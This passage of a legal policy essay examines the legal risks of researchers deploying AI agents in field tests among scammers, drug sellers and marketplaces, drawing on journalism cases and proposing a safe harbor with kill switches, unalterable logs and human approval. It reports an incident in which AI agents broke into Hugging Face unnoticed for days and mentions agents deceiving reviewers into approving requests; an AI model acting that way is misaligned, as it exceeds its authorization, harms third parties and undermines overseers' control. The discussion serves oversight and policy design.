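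Food Lion sued ABC over how it had obtained the footage, not for defamation. A jury awarded Food Lion more than $5.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $315,000. In *Food Lion, Incorporated v. Capital Cities/ABC, Inc* (1999), the Fourth Circuit threw out the fraud claim and all of the punitive damages with it. The reporters had lied, but Food Lion couldn't show that relying on the lies had cost it anything. One supervisor thought her recruit would "make a good meat wrapper", and Food Lion had paid the reporters for work they actually did.

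The reporters still lost on two claims. The judges held that they had been disloyal to Food Lion while it employed them, and that they had trespassed by filming against its interests in areas closed to the public. Food Lion received $1 for each claim. The court did not let the company recover sales it lost after the broadcast, because that would have awarded it damages for publication without requiring it to prove defamation.

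The award was only $2, but the dispute lasted nearly seven years and probably cost ABC several million dollars. Both reporters did more undercover work afterwards, but neither took a job with a target again. In 2001 North Carolina's highest court said that the federal trial judge had misread state law, which does not treat disloyalty as a separate claim. The ruling came too late to help ABC. A university deciding whether to approve a field test would probably worry more about the legal fees than the damages.

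In the platform case, the operator faces a similar legal risk. The reporters lost because of duties they had taken on as employees, and an agent that opens a marketplace account also takes on duties under the terms of service. The court's reasoning on fraud does not protect an operator from prosecution either, because it relied on the absence of a loss, which is no defence to a criminal charge after *Kousisis*.

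The case most favourable to field tests also involved *PrimeTime Live*. In 1993 the programme sent seven people with hidden cameras to pose as patients at branches of the Desnick Eye Center. According to the Seventh Circuit's *Desnick v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc.* (1995), five were old enough for Medicare, the public insurance scheme that would pay for cataract surgery. The clinic told four of those five they needed the operation, but a professor hired by ABC said they didn't. The clinic told the two younger testers they didn't need surgery.

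The clinic alleged that a producer had promised its owner there would be no undercover filming. Even so, the court dismissed its claims for trespass, invasion of privacy, eavesdropping and fraud (MediaLawLetter, 1995). The court revived a libel claim over the programme's statement that the clinic had rigged a test machine. That claim failed in 2000 because the clinic couldn't prove "actual malice" (knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility), according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Dismissal of libel suit against ABC's "PrimeTime Live" upheld* (2000).

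Judge Richard Posner reasoned that consent to enter can be valid even if the visitor lies about why they have come. Otherwise a restaurant critic who hid her identity would be trespassing. The test patients had entered offices open to anyone, filmed their own conversations with doctors, disrupted nothing and exposed no intimate details. Posner compared them with people who pose as home buyers to detect racial discrimination.

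A marketplace that lets anyone open an account resembles the clinic's waiting room in *Desnick*. But the test patients dealt only with the clinic's staff, whereas an agent's fake listings can waste real shoppers' time. Courts also disagree about whether consent obtained by lying is valid. The Fourth Circuit praised Posner's analysis in *Desnick*, but it also cited a New York decision against a reporter who entered a medical office using false identification and insurance cards. An operator whose agent uploads a false identity card is closer to that reporter than to the test patients.

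### A good purpose and illegal material

In 1995 Larry Matthews, an award-winning radio journalist, made a series about child abuse images online and told the FBI what he had found. He said that he continued the investigation as a freelancer the following year, and that people trading the images would talk to him only if he sent them some. The FBI documented about 160 images that he had sent or received. The trial judge refused to let him argue to a jury that he had been working on a story, so he pleaded guilty to two counts and appealed.

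Matthews lost in *United States of America v. Lawrence Charles Matthews* (2000). Judge Diana Motz wrote for the Fourth Circuit that the First Amendment gave him no defence, because the images harm children regardless of why someone trades them. Prosecutors had to prove that he knew what he was sending and receiving, but not that he had a bad motive.

Motz relied partly on the case of a small-town mayor who had sold crack cocaine and said he was running his own undercover investigation. The court had upheld his conviction because he knew what he was selling. This precedent is more relevant to most operators, since the purchase case involves drugs. Supplying drugs is a more serious offence than buying them for a test, but the argument that the purpose excuses the act fails for the same reason.

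Motz acknowledged that one trial court had let a psychiatrist raise a research defence over such images and that another had let an academic do so, but she disagreed with them. Her ruling binds federal courts in only five states. A researcher elsewhere could still try the argument, but planning a study around it would be reckless.

Matthews also failed to get a shorter sentence, because he couldn't prove that journalism was his only purpose. FBI agents who searched his home had found no notes on the subject. He began an 18-month prison term after exhausting his appeals, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law* advised reporters who expect to claim a journalist's privilege to keep proof of their intent to publish, but said that even solid proof probably wouldn't have saved Matthews. An ethics board's file gives researchers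 similar proof of their purpose, but if the material is illegal to hold, the file would help them no more than such proof would have helped Matthews.

### The prosecution of Tim Burke

Tim Burke, an independent journalist in Florida, is being prosecuted for hacking after obtaining unaired Fox News footage, including antisemitic remarks that the musician Ye had made in an interview. Prosecutors say that Burke and another man, Marco Gaudino, used passwords that didn't belong to them to enter private systems. Keys (2026) reports in *Fox News leaker seeks permanent end to wiretap case* that Burke admits using a password and recording video feeds. Burke argues that the feeds were open to anyone who could work out their addresses, much like unlisted YouTube videos.

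In May 2023 the FBI raided Burke's home and office and took nine computers, seven hard drives, four phones and four notebooks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a project of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which supports Burke. In February 2024 prosecutors charged him with 14 felonies: one count of conspiracy, six of hacking and seven under the Wiretap Act. Gaudino pleaded guilty to conspiracy and received five years' probation.

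Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle dismissed the seven wiretapping counts in September 2025. The government had argued that it only had to show that Burke intentionally captured a communication using a device. Mizelle said that reading would let it charge anyone who streamed a YouTube video (from Bloomberg Law's *Journalist Wins First Amendment Fight Over Wiretap Allegations* (2025)). She held that prosecutors must also show that none of the law's exceptions applied, including the one for communications readily accessible to the public. But she added that Congress may lawfully prohibit what Burke allegedly did. She dismissed these counts because the government had misread the statute in a way that threatened everyone's speech, not because Burke was a journalist.

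The Justice Department appealed, then dropped the appeal on 9 September 2026, as the Freedom of the Press Foundation (2026) announced. A month later the department obtained a new indictment with 13 counts, including reworded wiretapping charges. In November Burke asked the court to dismiss those charges permanently. Even if he succeeds, he would still face the hacking and conspiracy counts. The court has set his trial for 7 December 2026.

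A verdict would matter to operators because an agent can easily do what Burke admits doing. It might find a working login on a public web page and try it, since people often publish demonstration passwords for anyone to use. Whether that is lawful depends on authorization, and Burke's First Amendment arguments haven't removed any of the original hacking counts. Until the courts settle this, an agent should use only logins its operator got from the system's owner. The wiretapping charges are less of a threat in the decoy case because the operator is a party to the conversation.

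### Click's hijacked computers

British journalists have gone further than Burke without being charged. In March 2009 the BBC technology programme *Click* took control of a botnet, a network of nearly 22,000 computers that criminals had infected and could command remotely. The programme had acquired it through online chatrooms. It made the computers send thousands of spam messages, then overwhelmed a website with traffic, which took only 60 of the machines. It then changed the wallpaper on the infected computers to warn their owners, and gave up control.

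The BBC said it had taken legal advice. It sent the spam only to inboxes it had set up itself, and the website it attacked belonged to Prevx, a security company that had agreed to the attack. These precautions protected the targets, but nobody had asked the owners of the 22,000 computers for permission to use them.

Struan Robertson, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, said that the BBC appeared to have broken the Computer Misuse Act, though he thought a prosecution very unlikely because the programme had probably done no harm. Security specialists objected to the BBC's paying criminals and using strangers' machines for a demonstration that could have taken place in a laboratory. The BBC replied that the public had a strong interest in seeing what botnets can do and that it had no criminal intent, but the Act's basic offence doesn't require a bad motive.

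No prosecution followed, but few universities could count on the sympathy that prosecutors may feel for a national broadcaster.

### Reuters and the ingredients for fentanyl

In 2024 Reuters published an investigation in which its reporters bought the ingredients and equipment for making fentanyl. They found sellers online and spent $3,607, mainly in bitcoin. A few sellers were scammers, but the reporters received 12 chemicals that independent chemists said could be used to make the drug. The main ingredients would have been enough for at least three million tablets.

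Reuters' most important legal precaution was to buy only the ingredients for fentanyl and never make the drug. Many of these chemicals have lawful uses, and American law mainly punishes people who possess regulated ones intending to make a drug illegally, or with good reason to believe that someone else will. A reporter with no such plan has a real defence, but someone who orders finished pills has none. Importing some of the chemicals also requires registration or advance notice to the Drug Enforcement Administration, whatever the buyer's intent.

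The most serious objection is that Reuters paid people who supply drug traffickers. It could have avoided this by stopping once it had a price, but then it couldn't have shown that the parcels would get through. That is a good reason to spend $3,607, but not $300,000. No charges against the reporters have become public, and the investigation was part of a series that won a Pulitzer Prize in 2025.

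A team that wants to run the purchase case could learn from this choice of goods. If the team wants to know whether an agent can find a supplier, negotiate and arrange delivery, it may be able to test this with something lawful to own. It would still need advice on import rules and sanctions.

### How British prosecutors weigh journalism

Britain has a more explicit system for cases like *Click*'s. Since 2012 the Crown Prosecution Service, which brings most criminal cases in England and Wales, has had guidance on offences that journalists commit while working. If the evidence is strong enough for a charge, prosecutors ask whether the conduct served the public interest, for example by exposing a crime. They then assess the conduct's overall criminality, including the harm to victims, whether it was repeated, and whether lawful methods would have worked as well. If the public interest outweighs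 the criminality, a prosecution is less likely.

Sky News benefited from this approach. In 2008 one of its reporters secretly read the emails of John Darwin, who had faked his death in a canoe so that his wife could claim the insurance money. Sky gave what it found to the police. In 2013 prosecutors decided not to charge the reporter, because the public interest served by his conduct outweighed its potential criminality. They could weigh a specific benefit, evidence in a fraud case, against a small number of victims. A field test is usually meant to produce general knowledge, and that benefit is harder to weigh.

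Some British offences also include a defence for journalism. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to obtain personal data without the consent of the organization that controls it, but a person has a defence if they acted for journalism, intending to publish, and reasonably believed that the public interest justified it. The same defence expressly covers academic work. The Terrorism Act 2000 makes it a crime to possess information useful to terrorists, with an exception that covers both journalism and academic work.

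The Computer Misuse Act has no such defence for journalists or researchers, so both depend on prosecutors' discretion. Prosecutors must consider the public interest in every case, so a university could make much the same argument as a journalist, even though the media guidance is not written for researchers.

### How far the comparison holds for researchers

Researchers can fairly claim to share the features that make undercover reporting defensible, since they work for the public's benefit and intend to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Investigative Deception Across Social Contexts* finds the same features in civil rights testers, undercover police officers and union organizers who take jobs under false pretences. All of them deceive people who would much rather keep the information hidden, yet the law widely accepts what they do. Journalists disagree about whether undercover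 work is ethical, so civil rights testers may be the better model for the platform case. They also measure how a business treats its customers.

It is also unclear who qualifies for the American protections for reporters. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *U.S. v. Burke*, the government suggested in court that Burke might not be a "professional journalist" under Florida law. The committee urged the judges to look instead at what a person does, a test that would help academics. But a computer scientist running decoys can still expect to have to argue about their status, as Burke, a former editor at a sports website, has had to.

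The Privacy Protection Act of 1980, a federal law, already uses a functional test. It restricts searches for the work materials of anyone who intends to publish a book, newspaper, broadcast or something similar, so it may cover an academic writing a paper. But it makes an exception if the person is suspected of a crime connected with the materials, as a researcher often would be when a field test goes wrong. *Journalist Under Prosecution Sues Government For Seizing His Work* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that Burke sued the government under the Act in September 2026 over the warrants it used against him.

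Source protection is weaker for researchers than for reporters. Nearly every American state gives reporters some right to keep their sources secret, but many of these rules don't mention academics. In 1993 the sociologist Rik Scarce spent more than five months in jail for refusing to tell a grand jury about the animal rights activists he had studied. Unlike reporters, researchers can get a federal certificate of confidentiality, which lets them refuse to identify participants in some health and behavioural studies. A scammer who talks to a decoy has received no promise of secrecy, so the decoy's operator has less reason to resist a subpoena. The operator has more reason to resist if the scammer is a trafficked worker, whom the transcripts could expose to prosecution or reprisals.

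Reporters also benefit from official restraint. Justice Department rules have long required senior approval before prosecutors charge a journalist over newsgathering, although the department weakened its protections for the press in 2025. The only equivalent for researchers is the 2022 charging policy, which covers little of what agents do in field tests. Prosecutors also know from a long history of public disputes with newspapers that pursuing reporters can cause them trouble, but they have almost no such experience with people who run AI agents.

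Scale also weakens the comparison between journalists and AI agents. ABC sent two people into Food Lion and seven into the eye clinic, while CHATTERBOX talked to hundreds of accounts in seven weeks. Posner's ruling in *Desnick* depended partly on the test patients not having disrupted the business, which would be harder to argue for an agent making thousands of bookings. A reporter who realises she is deceiving the wrong person can also stop at once, but an agent may repeat the mistake in every conversation until someone reads the log.

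But a larger test can establish things that a reporter's small one can't. Sending seven patients to a clinic can show that it recommends unnecessary surgery, but not how often. An operator who needs a reliable rate has a good reason to run hundreds of conversations, and a prosecutor applying the British test would want to know why fifty weren't enough. Researchers often calculate the sample size they need before they start, and in a field test that calculation should go in the file the lawyers review.

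## What a safe harbor for agent field tests would need

No legislature appears to have written a safe harbor for researchers who deploy AI agents among scammers, so one would need new law. Two proposals offer a starting point. In Britain, the CyberUp Campaign has written a legal test for hacking cases that doesn't depend on the consent of the computer's owner. In the United States, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has drafted a bill to stop platforms from suing researchers.

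### Two proposals to build on

The test in the CyberUp Campaign's *Protecting legitimate cyber security activity* (2021) has four parts, and a defendant must satisfy all of them:

- The likely benefits of the access outweighed the likely harms.
- The defendant took reasonable steps to reduce the risk. If a safer method would have achieved the same result, that counts against them.
- The defendant acted honestly and in good faith. A court could consider what they did afterwards, such as whether they reported their findings.
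- The defendant was competent, which they could show through qualifications, a professional role or earlier research.

A court would judge the access by what the defendant could foresee at the time. The defence would still apply if the access caused damage that nobody could have foreseen, but it wouldn't cover a reckless intrusion that happened to lead to a useful discovery. This standard would protect someone who operates an agent less than someone who accesses the system directly, because published incidents have made harm by agents easier to foresee, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues.

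CyberUp's defence is for people who couldn't get permission. A briefing by the CyberUp Campaign (2023) explains that security work often involves the computers of criminals and their victims, who haven't agreed to it and may never do so. The draft clauses in the CyberUp Campaign's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill submission* (2026) would protect people who prove that their actions were necessary to detect or prevent crime, or justified in the public interest. The defence addresses the lack of consent only in hacking law, so it wouldn't excuse fraud or a drug offence.

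The draft bill in the Knight Institute's *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research* (2022) would remove civil and criminal liability for collecting certain information from a platform in order to inform the public. Researchers could use false accounts, but they would have to protect users' privacy, take reasonable measures to avoid misleading users, and not materially burden the platform's technical operation. The Federal Trade Commission would write the detailed rules.

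This would suit an account that only watches what a platform recommends. An agent that posts fake listings misleads users on purpose, and a private chat with a scammer isn't the public information that the bill mainly covers. The bill also prohibits sharing the collected information with a government body, so a researcher couldn't give a scammer's bank details to the police.

The Knight Institute had first asked Facebook, in 2018, to adopt a similar exception voluntarily. Facebook refused after several months, claiming that it couldn't tell good-faith uses from bad ones. US senators later put a research safe harbor into a bill that didn't pass, and the Knight Institute has since welcomed a newer version.

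Recent American AI bills mostly regulate developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), by the security-research project Disclose.io, found no safe harbor in any of the ten bills it reviewed, even for authorized security research that uses an advanced model. Connecticut's law defines a cyberattack as unauthorized access, so an authorized test falls outside the risks that developers must plan for, but the law doesn't stop a developer from treating the test as misuse.

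### Who qualifies

A legislature could protect accredited people, approved institutions, or anyone whose conduct meets a set standard.

Accreditation is easy to check, which may be why British officials chose it for the legal defence to hacking charges they described in May 2026. But one respondent to the CyberUp Campaign's consultation said that "some criminals do have certificates, they just do crime in their spare time." CyberUp would count qualifications in a defendant's favour without requiring them.

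Institutions usually have ethics boards, money and staff who will still be there when a complaint arrives a year later. John Child, a criminal law professor at the University of Birmingham, told MPs that the law could make a company liable if it failed to ensure that its staff used their new freedom responsibly (TheyWorkForYou, *Examination of Witness*, 2026). However, limiting protection to institutions would exclude independent researchers, and some universities might block a study that could embarrass a donor.

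The Knight Institute proposes protecting a research project regardless of who runs it. It argues that people without formal credentials do much useful work, and that letting platforms or officials decide who counts as a researcher would undermine the protection. This seems the best approach for field tests too. But an agent can harm many people before anyone notices, so operators should also have to show that they can pay for the damage. An independent researcher could buy insurance or work with a university that has it.

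### Which offences

A list of excused acts is safer than a general excuse for research, which could cover buying drugs or possessing child abuse images. The list could include using accounts in ways a platform prohibits, inventing an identity, deceiving someone to get information, recording one's own conversations, and not disclosing that an agent is an AI. Acts involving illegal goods or payments to people under sanctions would stay off the list and require a licence.

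The list should name specific acts, because people define broad labels differently. Lawfare, a website on national security law, counts infiltrating criminal forums, using false identities and making controlled purchases as "hack back". The experts in the CyberUp Campaign's *New Research* considered hack back illegitimate, but they accepted honeypots (decoy systems that attract attackers) and proportionate threat intelligence, which can involve reading a criminal forum under a false name. A law that excluded hack back without defining it might exclude the decoy case.

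The safe harbor also shouldn't cover disrupting criminals' operations. RUSI, a British defence think tank, describes a cyberattack that cancelled more than 800 hospital operations. Private companies identified the attackers within days and mapped their servers, but the Computer Misuse Act barred the companies from disrupting them. There may be good reasons to change that law, but they don't concern research. Criminals often work through hijacked computers, so an agent that attacked their servers could damage another victim's machine.

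For the same reason, operators shouldn't get protection for agents that break into a scammer's website. A defence like CyberUp's could cover a person who does that work and can stop to ask whose computer it is.

### Approval before or after the test

The CyberUp Campaign rejected a suggestion that researchers clear their plans with the police or intelligence services. It argued that this would replace a permission researchers can't get with one that takes too long to get. Under its proposal and the Knight Institute's, researchers would decide for themselves whether they qualify, and a court would check only if someone took action against them. Longpre and colleagues' proposal for AI developers is similar.

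Judging the work afterwards lets researchers respond quickly to a new kind of scam, but they carry more of the risk. Under CyberUp's proposal, the defendant would have to prove the defence, which in England normally means showing that it more likely than not applies. A doctoral student may not want to run a study if only a trial can settle whether the defence covers it.

A better arrangement would require operators to file their protocol with an independent body before starting. The body could advise the operator and keep a dated copy, but only the riskiest steps, such as paying a criminal, would need approval in advance. An operator who followed the filed protocol would have strong evidence of good faith.

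### Private suits and harm to bystanders

In 2021, CyberUp accepted that a successful defence to a criminal charge wouldn't necessarily remove civil liability. In its 2026 submission, it says it now wants to protect researchers from "unjust civil litigation". But its draft clauses provide a defence only to "a charge", so they wouldn't stop a marketplace from suing a researcher for breach of contract.

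This gap would defeat much of the purpose of a safe harbor for tests on platforms, since LinkedIn stopped hiQ with private claims. The Knight Institute's bill would bar civil claims as well as criminal liability. Platforms could still put up technical barriers, but they couldn't sue researchers for getting past them while following the bill's rules.

Barring every civil claim would also take away bystanders' right to sue. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, said the models had imposed "a real cost on an uninvolved third party" (LawAI). The safe harbor should therefore bar a platform's claims for breach of its terms, unauthorized access and trespass, but still let people sue for actual harm they suffer.

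The safe harbor should also make operators compensate bystanders for losses without requiring proof of carelessness. The operator chose to run the test and the public may benefit from it, so there is little reason for a stranger to bear the loss. This would make field tests more expensive and might prevent some useful ones. Few people would file a claim over an evening wasted on a fake sofa listing, so operators could offer a small fixed payment and an explanation in such cases.

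Compensation might also make the proposal easier to pass. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, found broad agreement among policymakers, regulators and lawyers that AI companies should face consequences for such incidents. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". Legislators who hear such views are unlikely to grant immunity without compensation for victims.

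### Conditions for using an agent

Some conditions would apply to any undercover study, but agents need extra ones because they work quickly, improvise and can repeat a mistake hundreds of times.

**Human approval.** A person should approve any step that could create a new legal problem, such as opening an account, submitting a form, sending a file or paying, so that the agent can't commit the operator to something nobody considered. Approval is useless if the reviewer doesn't check each request, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) recommends studying how agents might deceive people into rubber-stamping their requests. Reviewers should therefore see the actual message or payment, not the agent's summary of it.

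**Spending caps** limit how much money can reach criminals. The same paper suggests wallets that require a human signature for each payment. The cap should apply to the whole project, because 500 agents that each make one $50 purchase would spend $25,000.

Capping the total number of conversations, and how many run at once, reduces the number of people affected by a bad instruction. The operator could base the total cap on the sample size the study needs, and the cap on simultaneous conversations on how much the staff can read each day.

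**The agent would not be allowed to contact unconfirmed targets first.** It could write first to an account only if the team had recently received a scam message from it, or if a person had checked an advertisement the account had posted. This rule would protect people whose numbers appear in scam reports by mistake.

A safe harbor would need to require a stop control that lets a person halt every agent at once and that the agents can't change. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, 2026). Operators need their own control. In the platform case, it should also take down the agent's listings so that shoppers can't keep replying to them after the agent has stopped.

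The operator should keep a full log of instructions, approvals and actions. The agent shouldn't be able to edit it, and someone should read it daily. The log helps a court judge intent, and reading it daily catches problems early. OpenAI's agents went undetected for days during the Hugging Face incident, according to *The OpenAI Hugging Face incident demands urgent congressional oversight* in Tech Policy Press.

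**Prompt reporting.** If the agent does something unplanned that affects an outsider, the operator should tell that person and the independent body within, say, three days of finding out, so that the person has a chance to limit the damage. Prosecutors shouldn't be able to use an honest report as evidence against the operator, because that would give operators a reason to avoid looking for problems.

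The operator would need **insurance** so that harmed bystanders get paid even if the operator has no money. An insurer would probably also question the operator closely about the other conditions before selling a policy.

Decoy operators often want a model that refuses less, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) warns that disabling safeguards on a highly capable model connected to outside networks supports a plausible claim of recklessness under American hacking law. A safe harbor could let operators relax the model's refusals on the condition that controls outside the model limit the sites it can reach and the actions it can take.

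Legislators don't have to write all the technical details themselves. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish standards and best practices for securing agents. If Congress passes it, a safe harbor could refer to those standards, which the institute can update more easily than Congress can amend a law.

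### Objections and replies

Critics fear that criminals would claim the protection. Computer Weekly's *CyberUK 2026* (2026) reports that Patrick Vallance gave this reason for rejecting a British hacking defence. But according to the CyberUp Campaign, he had recommended a public-interest defence before he became a minister, when he was the government's chief scientific adviser. Child called it "almost ridiculous" to think such criminals could show that they acted in the public interest.

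Most criminals would have no protocol on file and would have kept the money. A more careful criminal could file a respectable protocol and run a fraud alongside it. The safe harbor wouldn't protect the fraud, because it would cover only acts within the protocol. The drawback, probably a small one, is that investigators might lose time working out which acts those were.

Field tests could also spoil police work, for example if an agent's clumsy questions made a seller disappear just before an arrest. Operators could reduce this risk by notifying the police before any test on a criminal market. The police could then ask for a delay without giving a reason. The delay would need a time limit, since a permanent veto would let the police block a study of their own failures. Notice wouldn't help much when the scammers are in another country, because the police there may never hear about it. Child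 told MPs that protecting researchers would produce better intelligence and more prosecutions. This is plausible for security companies that already share what they find, but less so for academics who delete their data.

Some tests could fund crime, though most needn't pay anyone. The safe harbor should cover only payments approved in advance. When a purchase is essential, a small payment can be worth making, as it was when researchers hired email hackers and helped Google find hundreds of targeted accounts. But the seller keeps the money whatever the study finds, and if many teams used agents to buy from the same market, their payments could add up even if each team stayed within its cap. The independent body should therefore track the total.

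The hardest objection to answer is that deception can harm bystanders and people forced to work in scams, whose supervisors may punish them for wasted hours. Limiting the length of conversations would reduce the harm. The agent could also stop when a scammer mentions being held or beaten, and the operator could keep identifying details out of published transcripts. Offering help could get the worker punished if a supervisor reads the chat.

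None of this removes the risk, so the study has to be valuable enough to justify it. A safe harbor could adopt the conditions that Xiao and colleagues set for deception, and count forced workers among the people those conditions protect. That would probably rule out tests meant only to waste scammers' time.

Child wanted defendants to be able to justify their work in court without relying on "the good will of a prosecutor". The MP Sarah Russell suggested to him that prosecutors would never think it right to charge people for helpful security work. Child agreed that prosecutions weren't the problem, but said that as long as the work is a crime, people will avoid it or do it without proper insurance. They also can't be open with the authorities, because no industry will list its own offences for prosecutors.

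The evidence that fear of legal action stops research is mixed. The CyberUp Campaign reports that 71% of threat intelligence researchers in its 2023 survey worried about accidentally breaking the Computer Misuse Act. Several teams have run decoys without a safe harbor, but they were willing to take the risk, so their work doesn't show how many others gave up. The objection that a safe harbor is unnecessary is weaker for private suits, because prosecutors can't stop them.

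### A draft rule for the three cases

A workable rule could give operators a defence to the listed offences, and to a platform's claims over its terms, unauthorized access or trespass, if they prove that:

- the study had public value, and no safer or less deceptive method would have answered its question
- they filed the protocol before starting and followed it
- they met the conditions on agents, and promptly reported and corrected any lapse
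- they took no money, and bought only lawful goods that the independent body had approved
- they had the means to compensate bystanders

| Case | Protected | Not protected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | Waiting for scammers to write, then asking questions under an invented name | Texting unconfirmed numbers, accepting money or breaking into a scam site | Continuing when the scammer may be a forced worker |
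| Purchase | Haggling until the seller gives a payment address | Paying for pills | Buying a lawful substitute from an anonymous seller |
| Platform | Posting listings and removing them before anyone pays | Taking a payment, or leaving listings up to count victims | Replacing accounts that the marketplace has banned |

In the decoy case, the rule would protect the bookkeeper's operator from WhatsApp as well as from prosecutors. The doubt about forced workers arises because the rule requires that no safer method would work. A team studying how scam compounds control their workers might have a reason to continue that a team counting payment addresses wouldn't have. But the first team might be able to learn the same things more safely from survivors, and a court could reasonably expect it to ask them first.

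In the purchase case, the team could learn whether an agent can find a dealer and agree a price, but paying for the pills would still require a drug licence that covers the purchase. If the agent bought something lawful, such as an empty pill press, the independent body could approve the payment, and the rule would have to excuse the false name so that the purchase didn't count as fraud. The rule wouldn't excuse paying a seller who is under sanctions, so an approved purchase could still lead to a penalty until the Treasury licensed small research payments.

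A safe harbor would help most in the platform case, because a marketplace could no longer end a careful study by threatening to sue, though it could still ban the accounts. If a ban or a warning letter ended the legal protection, the marketplace could again stop the study. But if operators could always return with new accounts, the marketplace couldn't get rid of an agent that was bothering its customers. One solution is to require the operator to pause when the marketplace objects and let the independent body decide within a week whether the test may continue. The marketplace would then know about the test and might watch for new accounts, so the results from before the pause would be more reliable.
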